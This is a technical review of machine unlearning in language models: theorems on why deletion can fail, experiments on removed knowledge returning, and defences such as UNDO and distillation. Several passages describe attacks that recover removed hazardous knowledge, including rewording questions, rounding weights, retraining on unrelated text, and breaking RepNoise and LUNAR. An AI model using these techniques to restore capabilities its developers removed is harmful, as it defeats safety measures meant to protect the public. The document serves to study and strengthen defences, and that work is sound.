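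In the three-point example, the forget set is now (3, 7). A model trained on this point last ends at 2.172, as before, and one trained on it first, followed by (1, 2) and (2, 3), ends at 1.854. Retraining without (3, 7) gives 0.72 in both cases. After 14 steps of gradient ascent on (3, 7) with a step size of 0.01, the model trained on the point first is at 0.73, almost exactly the retrained value. The model trained on it last is still at 1.79 and takes about 27 steps to get close. Both models overshoot if the ascent continues, and the gap between them grows by 9% with each step, from 0.32 at the start to about 24 after 50 steps.

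Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with more weights than training examples. Training has two stages, on datasets A and B, and each stage minimizes

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

The first term fits the new data, and the second keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them. One model trains on A and then B, the other on B and then A. Let Δ₀ be the difference between their weights. Both models then go through gradient ascent on the same k forget examples, X_U, with step size η. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels, which leaves a simple rule for the difference after t steps:

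Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U

The matrix M stretches the directions that the forget examples span and leaves every other direction alone. If any part of Δ₀ lies in the stretched directions, that part grows exponentially. Yu and colleagues show that some part of it does, with probability 1. The average squared difference between the two models' predictions on test data therefore eventually exceeds

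c · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

for some positive c and ρ. Once the two models are far enough apart, no single retrained model can be close to both.

The exponential growth is a less serious problem than it sounds. Gradient ascent on a squared loss makes almost any linear model diverge if it runs long enough, whatever order the data came in, and nobody would run it that long. In practice, the order matters through its effect on the first few steps, and the theorem gives no useful bound on that effect. In the three-point example, each model does pass through the right answer, but the right moment to stop depends on the training history, which a local method doesn't have access to.

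Yu and colleagues therefore tested short runs on language models. They took five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and trained each on four further datasets: general instructions, the invented authors from *TOFU*, solutions to school-level maths problems from GSM8K, and refusals to answer unsafe questions. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets kept the same order. Removing the refusals therefore leaves the same training sequence in all four cases, so the target for unlearning is also the same. The researchers then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO.

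The change in GSM8K accuracy after unlearning varied by over 20 percentage points depending on the order of training. With gradient ascent, the spread was 24 percentage points for Llama2-13B and 28 for Qwen2.5-14B. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. The example with three training points behaves the same way, because a model fits a point well just after training on it, so gradient ascent starts with a small gradient. This can't fully explain the results for language models, because some models diverged even though their predictions were nearly identical before unlearning began.

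Training order also affected whether unlearning generalized to other wordings. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B a refusal and two phrasings of a harmful answer for each of 40 prompts, in all six possible orders. They then made the model unlearn one of the phrasings. The other phrasing also dropped below the refusal only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted phrasing first.

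These experiments compare unlearned models only with one another. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) compares them with a retrained model by measuring performance along a straight line between the two sets of weights. For most methods, performance on the forget set did not change smoothly along the line, even when the two models were about equally useful. This suggests that unlearning and retraining arrive at different solutions. But two networks trained separately on identical data can also show this pattern, so it is weak evidence that the unlearned model still holds the knowledge.

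Yu and colleagues' proof covers only gradient ascent in linear models, so the word "impossibility" in their paper's title overstates the result. A different kind of method might work out from the weights how far to change them, even without the rest of the training data.

### Information that training throws away

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that, for several learning algorithms, no method can remove the influence of training data using only the trained model and the data to be forgotten (the forget set).

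The clearest case is a threshold learner, which classifies numbers as negative or positive by setting a threshold at the smallest positive example in its training data. Suppose the positive examples are 10, 20 and 60 in one dataset and 10, 50 and 60 in another. The learner returns 10 for both. If the 10 is then deleted, retraining would give 20 for the first dataset and 50 for the second. But the unlearning method receives the same input in both cases, a threshold of 10 and a request to delete 10, so it can't give the right answer for both. It would need the next-smallest positive example, which the original threshold doesn't record.

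Radić and colleagues extend this to randomized methods that only have to match retraining approximately. A number ε limits how far the distribution of unlearned models may be from the distribution of retrained ones. The method must also leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Without this condition, a method could pass by ignoring its input and always returning the same useless model. If N datasets produce the same trained model, but retraining after the same deletion gives N widely separated results, the method has to put a reasonable amount of probability near each of them. Because these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, ε must be at least roughly log N.

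Forget-only methods can fail even more badly on a support-vector machine. In its simplest form, this model separates two classes with the widest possible gap, and only the points at the edge of the gap determine the result. Take the positive points (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) and the negative point (−0.5, −0.5). The model's weights are (2, 0). Replacing the last two points with (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) leaves the weights unchanged. But retraining without (0.5, 0) gives (1, 1) for the first dataset and (1, −1) for the second, so the two boundaries are at right angles. Moving all the points closer to the origin can make the difference between the retrained weights arbitrarily large. Radić and colleagues conclude that no useful forget-only method can guarantee any fixed, finite ε for all datasets, even when it deletes only one example.

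A model can avoid these failures if it keeps enough information about its training data, and the paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on how much. The measure is mutual information, roughly the number of bits that the model reveals about the data. For a threshold learner with n training examples drawn from N possible values, Radić and colleagues construct a case where the ordinary model carries log(N/n) bits. To support accurate deletion of up to m examples, where m is at most half of n, it would need about

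m · log(N/n)

With 1,000 examples and about a million possible values, the ordinary model takes 10 bits of storage, and one that can handle any 100 deletions takes about 1,000 bits. Each deletion may expose the next positive example, so the model has to store a series of them. In this case, the obvious way is to store the 101 smallest positive examples.

The regression at the start of this section has the same requirement. Deleting (3, 7) was easy because the sums 14 and 29 were available. The slope of 2.07 alone would not have been enough. If the data had contained each of the three points twice, the sums would have been 28 and 58 and the slope would have been the same, but deleting one copy of (3, 7) would have given 37/19, or about 1.95, instead of 1.6. Radić and colleagues prove a similar result for ridge regression. In their example, positive and negative labels balance out so that every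 fitted weight is zero, whatever the number of examples. The correct weights after a deletion depend on that number, which nobody can recover from the fitted weights.

This qualifies Lee's comparison of weights to sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic can contain everything useful for prediction and still lack the information needed for deletion. The number of heads in ten coin flips is a sufficient statistic that allows exact deletion, but the largest of ten numbers drawn at random between 1 and an unknown limit is one that does not. The largest number is sufficient for estimating the limit because the other nine add nothing once it is known. If someone then withdraws the largest number, the new estimate depends on the second largest, which the statistic doesn't contain.

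This partly supports Lee, because it shows that compression can make exact deletion impossible. Lee attributes the difficulty to entangled skills, but the threshold model is a single number, with no skills to entangle. Exact deletion is impossible there because the necessary information is missing. It's also unclear how much of this applies to large neural networks, which memorize a good deal of their training data. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use that memorized data.

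### When the retained data is available

Both impossibility results assume that the unlearning method has no access to the retained data. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use retained data or prepare for deletion during training. For the threshold learner, the impossibility no longer holds if the method can look up the next positive example. Every forget-only method fails on support-vector machines, but Cao and Yang's method of resuming training can delete exactly from one because it uses the remaining examples. A developer removing a capability from its own model will normally have plenty of retained data, and most unlearning methods for language models use some.

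Retained data doesn't guarantee a good result, though. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, study where the damage falls when a method moves away from the retrained model. In linear regression, gradient ascent on a deleted example x_f raises the error on a retained example x_q, compared with retraining, by an amount that is approximately proportional to

⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

the square of the overlap between the two. An example with half the overlap suffers a quarter of the damage. They found a similar pattern in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. After it unlearned the digit 9, accuracy fell most on the digits that the network represented most like a 9.

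Dolgova and Stich also analyse a method that trains on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. In their linear model, using the entire retain set makes the predictions on those examples match what retraining would give. Predictions on new examples that resemble the forget set can still be wrong, because the random labels affect them. The damage is smaller if the method replaces the random labels with the predictions of a small model trained on similar retained examples. This suggests that part of the collateral damage comes from poorly chosen targets for the forget set, and that a better method could avoid it.

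Retrain equivalence is also a much stricter requirement than removing a capability. Radić and colleagues' proof relies on the retrained models being so far apart that no single model can be close to all of them. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous skill will accept any model that lacks the skill and keeps the others, so the same model might be acceptable whichever dataset the original was trained on. Retraining from scratch sets an upper limit on the computation needed to produce such a model. Neither theorem sets a lower limit when the retained data is available, so a method that needs far less computation could still exist.

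## Tests of whether removed knowledge returns

Researchers have tried to recover removed knowledge from models by rewording questions, rounding the weights, letting the model infer a missing fact from others, and training it further. Several of these studies have no oracle (a model never trained on the removed knowledge) for comparison, so it is harder to tell whether the knowledge had persisted.

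### Rewording questions and rounding weights

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested whether unlearning withstands persistent questioning. Microsoft Research presented the work in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion weights, on all 200 invented authors in *TOFU* and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods, which add material to each prompt and leave the weights unchanged, failed even on ordinary questions. With 20 authors to forget, a statistical test could easily distinguish the answers they produced from those of a model never trained on those authors.

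The other four methods, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, change the weights. AltPO resembles NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers. After a model had unlearned two authors with SimNPO, the same statistical test could hardly distinguish it from one that had never been trained on them. Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model ask the 40 questions about these authors in eight styles and rewrite the prompts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. The recovery rate was 73% for NPO, 75% for SimNPO and AltPO, and 84% for RMU, compared with 87.5% without any unlearning.

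These rates probably overstate how much knowledge survived. Gupta and colleagues compare them with the original model but not with one that never learned about the authors, which would also get some answers right by guessing. In their main example, the SimNPO model outputs Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone could guess from the surname. A person who checked ten replies disagreed with the automatic judge on three, and two of those were plausible but wrong answers that the judge had counted as recoveries. The four models also leaked different answers, although they started from the same weights, and the correlation between any two was at most 0.29.

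When Gupta and colleagues translated the same questions into seven other languages, without adding any persuasion, only 33 of 1,116 answers revealed the removed knowledge. They identified these answers by word overlap, so they may have missed correct answers in other scripts.

Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a study of hazardous knowledge in which 14 of 23 publicly released unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

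Rounding the weights is in one respect a cleaner test than questioning, because it can't give the model any hints, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the weights already. People often store each weight in four bits to save memory, which leaves only 16 possible values. The discussion-forum post *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports that this rounding restored a substantial fraction of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in a 2024 study, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. A likely reason is that unlearning moves most weights only slightly. Suppose the permitted values are 0.02 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.041 to 0.047. Both round to 0.04, so rounding cancels the change.

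### Facts that follow from other facts

A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter books are siblings may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. It can then infer the missing fact, as it could with the Louvre and France. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, aim for what they call deep unlearning, which also removes enough supporting facts to block the inference. Let u(t) be the model's confidence in a fact t after unlearning, and γ a low threshold. Deep unlearning of a target fact e requires

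u(e) ≤ γ, and min u(t) ≤ γ over the facts t in every supporting path

A supporting path is a chain of facts that together imply the target, so losing any one of them breaks it.

Their method first searches for these paths. It queries the model about the people involved and also decodes names from the model's intermediate activations, because some relevant names never appear in its answers. A language model then checks whether each path implies the target. Finally, the method chooses the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path, known as a minimum cut. A fact's weight is the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 70% confident that he is Ginny's, and 80% and 60% confident of the corresponding facts about their mother, Molly. The four facts have a total weight of 3.0, but removing only the two about Ginny,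 which have a total weight of 1.3, breaks both paths. An ordinary unlearning method then removes these two facts along with the target.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two models with about 30 billion weights, using relationships between Harry Potter characters that the models already knew. Removing only the target facts often left them inferable. Removing the minimum cut as well made the forgetting much deeper, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact. The search took about 80 seconds per target and can miss paths. How hard the supporting facts are to recover also depends on the unlearning method used.

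A network can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings without having kept any trace of that fact, because an oracle trained on books that name their parents but never call them siblings could infer it too. A model can therefore meet retrain equivalence and still fail at deep unlearning. Deep unlearning also requires some of the collateral damage, since the model in the example has to forget who Ginny's parents are.

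### Training on other material

Retraining an unlearned model on the forget set proves little by itself, because the training supplies the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by testing the model on facts that the retraining leaves out. Their definition of removal is strict. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete when the unlearned weights carry no information about the answer:

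I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

To estimate this, Deeb and Roger collected facts that are roughly independent of one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. A model based on Llama 3 8B unlearned all of them, and they then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. Since the year of one event says little about the year of another, correct answers should come mostly from what was left in the weights. They measured

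recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both accuracies taken after the same retraining.

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU, gradient ascent with ordinary training, and training on wrong answers, at settings that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. The measure gives some credit for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is still 81% of the original accuracy above chance.

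Stronger unlearning did not remove the knowledge either. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing and about the most collateral damage the test could measure. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the years.

The results were quite different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger made up names with random birth years, taught them to the model in a short extra round of training, and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the other two methods seem to have left very little of this knowledge in the model.

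The test could probably have detected the birthdays if the model had still stored them. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on those birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

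Deeb and Roger suspect that a short round of extra training makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one set of facts taught this way. If the pattern is general, tests on *TOFU* overstate how durable unlearning is, because models learn about its invented authors in the same way. The high recovery rates that Gupta and colleagues found on *TOFU* would then be rather surprising, which is one more reason to compare with a model that was never trained on the invented authors.

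Forgotten text can also return after retraining on quite different text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) made Llama-2-7b-chat memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it with one of five methods. Before unlearning, the model's completions of passages from the excerpt had an average overlap with the original of 0.84 out of 1. Unlearning reduced this to between 0.01 and 0.23. They then trained the model on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4 without any text from the excerpt, and the overlap rose to between 0.44 and 0.78. These facts can't supply the novel's wording, so much of it must have remained in the weights.

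Removed knowledge seems to return more easily the better the model had learned it. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b to memorize lists of first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony" a chosen number of times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, "Mark" came back in every test if the original lists had contained the pair seven times, in 23% of tests if they had contained it three times, and never if they had contained it once. They argue that unlearning makes each name less probable but leaves the association between the two names in place. Even training on gibberish brought back the pair in 9% of tests.

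Removed knowledge is also harder to recover after longer unlearning. When Hu and colleagues hid one book title per author in *TOFU* and retrained on other parts of the forget set, more than 70% of the hidden titles returned after light unlearning, but fewer returned after more unlearning. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports a similar pattern in image generators, where a few pictures readily restored a concept after short-term forgetting but were much less effective after long-term forgetting.

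### The role of sentence form

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, investigated what makes a retraining text effective at restoring forgotten knowledge. The BLUR benchmark had suggested that topic matters most, because texts closer to the forgotten topic recovered more. But those texts also came in larger sets, so the models trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave each set the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the difference disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, the filler text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry.

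These scores measure overlap with the original model's answers, so a model that had merely regained fluent English would also do better. Yoon and colleagues ran a stricter test on *TOFU*, in which the model had to give an invented author's full name exactly. They unlearned ten authors and then retrained on one of two sets. The first contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors. To compare the form of two sentences, they counted the single-character edits d needed to turn one into the other:

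similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

By this measure, "cat" and "cart" have a similarity of 0.75. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the questions about the same authors and 0.45 for the questions about different authors' names.

With all three unlearning methods tested, training on questions about different authors recovered more names than training on questions about the same authors, even though only the questions about the same authors contain the missing names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors brought names back within a few updates, while those about the same authors recovered none.

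The names returned because the answers have a fixed wording. Nearly all of them begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning had reduced the probability of this opening more than that of the name itself. Retraining on answers about other authors restored the opening, and the model then produced the name. Because the retraining covered other authors, the names themselves can only have come from the weights.

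### What fast relearning proves

Networks often lose old skills without any unlearning method. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, then on 17 involving the number two. After one round of the new problems, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. This effect, called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting, seems to contradict Lee, because almost any further training appears to remove knowledge with little computation.

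In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) found that after later training had disrupted a set of associations in a network, rehearsing a few of them restored the rest as well.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights w* answer every question correctly, and later training has added some random damage d. The error on a question with input x is then x · d. Rehearsing one question, x₁, until the answer is right again removes the part of d that lies along x₁. If x₂ is another question, both inputs have length 1 and their overlap is c = x₁ · x₂, the expected squared error on x₂ becomes

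(1 − c²) times what it was

although the rehearsal never used x₂. With an overlap of 0.5, the error falls by 25%.

Now take a model that never learned either answer and starts with all its weights at zero. If the two answers are unrelated random numbers with an average of zero and the same spread, training on x₁ changes the expected squared error on x₂ to

(1 + c²) times what it was

which is a rise of 25% for the same overlap. The same training helps the damaged model and hurts the one that never had the knowledge, so comparing the two reveals whether the knowledge persisted.

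Without such a comparison, fast relearning may not mean that the knowledge persisted. A model may relearn a skill quickly because it is generally competent, just as the networks that could compute simple parities soon learned to combine them. Retraining may also restore only the format of the answers or the fluency of the text, which a lenient score will count as knowledge. Comparing the model with an oracle given the same retraining distinguishes these explanations from persistent knowledge, because the oracle has the same general competence and can learn the same format.

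Slow relearning can also be misleading, because unlearning damages a model, and a damaged model may learn slowly even if it still has the knowledge. One could control for this by applying the same unlearning method to the oracle before retraining both models. Deeb and Roger point out that defences designed to make further training difficult also slow relearning, whether or not they remove any information.

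*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared unlearned image classifiers with an oracle, a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. After unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was about 50%. Training on the retain set alone brought it back to nearly 100%, while the oracle stayed at about 50%. General competence can't explain this difference, and neither can the content of the retraining data, since it was the same for both models.

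Few researchers can afford to train an oracle for a large language model. They can use unguessable facts instead, as Deeb and Roger did, but this doesn't work for skills. Coding, Deeb and Roger's example, doesn't divide into independent pieces that one could teach and test separately. The evidence for persistence in large models is therefore strongest for individual facts and memorized passages, while Lee is mainly concerned with whole capabilities.

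### Methods that report durable removal

Researchers claim that several methods remove knowledge durably without much computation. One of the more promising ideas is to make unlearning more selective. Sondej and Yang (2025) observe in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that activations on the forget set mix information specific to a fact with much that is common to all text. Their method finds the common part by computing the average activation over many texts and the directions in which activations vary most. It removes these directions from the activations and does the same with the gradients before calculating the unlearning update. It recomputes the common directions after each pass because they drift as the weights change.

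A small example shows why this might help with both collateral damage and persistence. In one layer, an update computed on a text with activations a changes the output on a text with activations r in proportion to the dot product a · r. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) for the forget text and (3, 0) for an ordinary text, where the first number represents a feature common to both texts and the second a feature specific to the forgotten fact. An unlearning step then changes the output by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 units on the forget text and by 3 × 3 = 9 units on the ordinary text. If someone then retrains the model on the ordinary text until its output there returns to normal, the output on the forget text also moves back by 9 units, which undoes 90% of the unlearning without using the forget text.

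If the method first removes the common direction, the forget text's activations become (0, 1). An update along this direction doesn't affect the ordinary text, so retraining on that text has nothing to repair and the unlearning survives. Without that step, the knowledge returns because repairing the collateral damage also restores it. Something similar may explain why filler text and stock phrases can restore forgotten answers. If so, some of the failures Lee cites come from imprecise updates.

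Even in the example, someone can still reverse the update by retraining on the forgotten fact itself or on text that shares its specific direction. Whether that is faster than teaching the fact to an oracle depends on what else remains in the network. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also looks for robustness in the minor components of a model's representations, the directions in which they vary least.

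In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a related projection. They choose a few layers that seem to store the target knowledge, push the activations there away from their original values, and filter out the parts of each update that would change how those layers process retained text. They report near-complete removal, with general performance falling by 3.1% on *MUSE* and 1.7% on WMDP. These losses are impressively small, but they are compatible with suppression as well as removal.

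Siddiqui and colleagues found that their image classifiers resisted relearning more when unlearning had moved the weights farther from their original values. They then designed methods that deliberately increase this distance, and these resisted relearning better than earlier methods. The example of the transformed word embeddings shows that distance can't be sufficient by itself, but it may still be a useful sign.

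Fan, Jia and colleagues, in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, address the problem that Lee describes, in which a small update undoes the unlearning. They use sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small disturbance. Applied to unlearning, it means minimizing

max L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ), over all disturbances δ of length at most ρ

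where L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set. The model should therefore still do badly after any change to the weights smaller than ρ. Retraining can go further than that. With ρ at 0.1, a hundred steps of length 0.01 in the same direction would move the weights by 1, well outside the protected region. The technique can make relearning harder, but it doesn't follow that the information is gone.

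*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines gradient ascent with noise and reports better resistance to recovery while preserving accuracy on the retain set. It measures success partly by how long the model takes to relearn the forgotten data. This is a better test than asking the model questions, but it has the weakness Deeb and Roger describe, because a long delay may only mean the model has become harder to train.

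Making removed knowledge harder to recover can also damage knowledge the model should keep. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) adds a penalty to discourage training from creating neurons that merely hide the target knowledge. With a penalty weight of 0.0001, the model was highly vulnerable to both attacks used to recover the knowledge. A weight of 0.001 made it less vulnerable. At 0.01, accuracy began to fall on material that should have stayed but was not in the retain set, and at 1.0 it fell on the retain set too. A usable setting seems to exist in this experiment, but the range is narrow.

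Yoon and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, paraphrasing the questions in the forget set before unlearning so that they no longer share one form. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased questions, retraining on other authors' names no longer brought back the forgotten ones. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which reduced the damage. Its average score on the invented authors it was meant to keep was 0.31 out of 1, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original wording. But paraphrasing also halved the similarity between the forget set and the retraining questions, so the test no longer targeted the form of the unlearned text. Retraining on equally varied questions might recover more.

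Some methods call their results erasure on the basis of what the model says. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, find a direction d in the activations that is associated with a person and remove it:

h′ = h + α(h · d)d, with α starting at −1

Mahmood and colleagues then train a small add-on to the weights to reproduce this effect permanently. On *TOFU*, the unlearned model scored 0.99 for similarity to a retrained one, but SimNPO had scored 0.999 and the questions that Gupta and colleagues asked still recovered the knowledge. Mahmood and colleagues also tested the removal of knowledge about real people from nine models. They count the knowledge as truly erased if a model seldom mentions the person's name and gives it little probability early in the answer. Four of the nine models met both criteria, but neither criterion measures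 how quickly the name would return with further training.

Methods that looked robust in their first tests have later failed under more thorough attacks. Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make retraining difficult. After trying many step sizes and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they could get by training the original model. LUNAR retrains a single matrix of weights so that the model answers "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten topic. It had resisted even attacks by people with access to the weights, but *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, a LessWrong post, reports two ways to recover the knowledge. One of them needed neither the original model nor any information about which layer LUNAR had changed.

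## Removal by retraining and distillation, and its cost

Lee doubts that knowledge can be removed with little compute, largely because a network that matched an oracle's outputs in one experiment still relearned quickly. Lee and colleagues also found a procedure that removes a skill far more durably, and measured how much training it takes.

### Matching an oracle's outputs

The language version of the experiment aimed to remove Korean and keep English, and each of its models had about 100 million weights. The models in the arithmetic version had about 300 million. There, the original model learned all four operations along with ordinary English text, while the oracle's data had more English in place of multiplication and division.

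Lee and colleagues then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's outputs. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both trained on the same kind of text as the original model, so the language students also saw Korean. If the oracle gives probability pᵢ to token i and the student gives it qᵢ, training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

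which is zero only if the two agree on every token. It fell almost to zero for both students.

The researchers then put both students and the oracle through the same relearning test. The student with the old weights soon regained Korean or multiplication and division, whichever had been removed. The student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. This was true at all ten step sizes they tried.

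The two students had the same teacher and ended up with nearly the same behaviour, so the difference in how easily they relearned must come from their starting weights. Something in the old weights remained after training to match the teacher, and it made relearning easy. Both students would have passed a test of retrain equivalence that compares only outputs.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is

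y = b · a · x

where a turns the input into a feature and b connects the feature to the output. If b is zero, the output is zero for every input, whatever the value of a. Now train the network to output 1 when x is 1, with a step size of 0.1. If e is the remaining error, 1 − ab, each step makes the updates

a ← a + 0.1 · e · b
b ← b + 0.1 · e · a

The larger a is, the faster b grows. The output passes 0.5 after 6 steps if a starts at 1, and after 31 steps if a starts at 0.1. Before this training, both networks always output zero, so nobody could have told them apart by their outputs.

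Oracle matching is an unusually favourable test for methods that train on outputs, because they normally have no oracle to copy. Its failure is good evidence that getting the outputs right isn't enough to remove knowledge. The evidence is weaker against methods that use a model's activations or weights to decide what to change, such as the more selective updates that Sondej and Yang proposed.

### Distilling into a new network

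The student that started from random weights ended up without the skill, but a developer who had an oracle would not need to train a copy of it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and distilled that model into a randomly initialized network of the same design. They call this method unlearn-and-distill. For the unlearning step, they tried entropy maximization, RMU, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training.

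In the language test, 100 steps of entropy maximization raised the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99, but on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. These models use Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.45. The teacher was therefore guessing almost at random on Korean. A student trained on Korean text with this teacher learns to copy those guesses and learns very little Korean.

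A commenter on Lee and colleagues' Alignment Forum post compares distilling an unlearned model to filtering the training data, with the unlearned model as an implicit classifier of harmful text. One advantage is that only the examples used for unlearning need labels, not the text used for distillation. Those examples came to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Distillation made relearning much slower with all three methods, and in some cases almost as slow as for the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was already poor. The model was meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, and before unlearning it answered about 87% of questions correctly in both groups. After RMU it scored 6.8% on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% after entropy maximization. The student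 also learns the teacher's mistakes, so distillation makes the removal harder to reverse but can't be expected to repair collateral damage.

The student trained for as many steps as the original model, so the method takes at least as much compute as retraining. Lee replies in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so for them the method adds only a short round of unlearning beforehand. This is a good argument for the smaller model, but the knowledge remains in the large one.

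### Damaging the network and repairing it

Lee and colleagues also looked for something between keeping the old weights and starting again. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), first suppresses the skill with an ordinary unlearning method. It then makes a damaged copy of the suppressed model and distils the undamaged version into it. The weights of the damaged copy are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

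where θ stands for the suppressed model's weights and N for random numbers of the kind used to initialize a new network. The setting α controls how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, this becomes

θ_damaged = 0.4θ + 0.06N

so each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random draw. A weight of 0.05 with a random draw of −0.03 would become 0.02 − 0.0018, or 0.0182. Setting both α and β to 1 gives an entirely new network.

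In the network with two weights, shrinking *a* from 1 to 0.4 raises the number of steps needed to pass 0.5 from 6 to 17. The old structure still helps, but less.

Lee and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. They stopped each distillation when the damaged copy had regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or had gone through the pretraining data once. They scored robustness as

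(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_oracle − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the forget set after relearning. A score of 0 means that UNDO did no better than unlearning alone, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as the oracle.

More damage made the models more robust but lengthened the repair. In the language test, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed the return of Korean. Multiplication and division needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. With α at 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data in the language test and 20% in the arithmetic test, and UNDO resisted 500 steps of relearning better than RepNoise or sharpness-aware minimization did.

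The saving may be smaller than these percentages suggest, because Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, and a distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one. If making the predictions takes one unit of computation, working out the gradient takes roughly two, so an ordinary training step takes about three. A distillation step with a teacher of the same size takes about four, because the teacher also has to process the text. If the steps are otherwise alike, 60–80% of the steps means about 80–107% of the computation.

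The noise mattered much less than the shrinking. For most values of α, changing β made little difference, and the method could work with no noise. This is rather surprising, because shrinking alone destroys no information. Multiplying every weight by 2.5 would undo a reduction to 40%. The knowledge must therefore disappear during distillation, as training builds new structure over the weakened old one. The attacks that Lee and colleagues list include shrinking the weights by another 5% before relearning, but not enlarging them. Enlarging them would be easy to test, though it wouldn't restore the old network exactly, since distillation has changed the weights by then.

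### A larger model with less data

The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with over two billion weights. Lee and colleagues tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, using an α of 0.25 and no noise. UNDO slowed relearning of both subjects, but the models scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Other methods achieved a similar balance between removal and damage.

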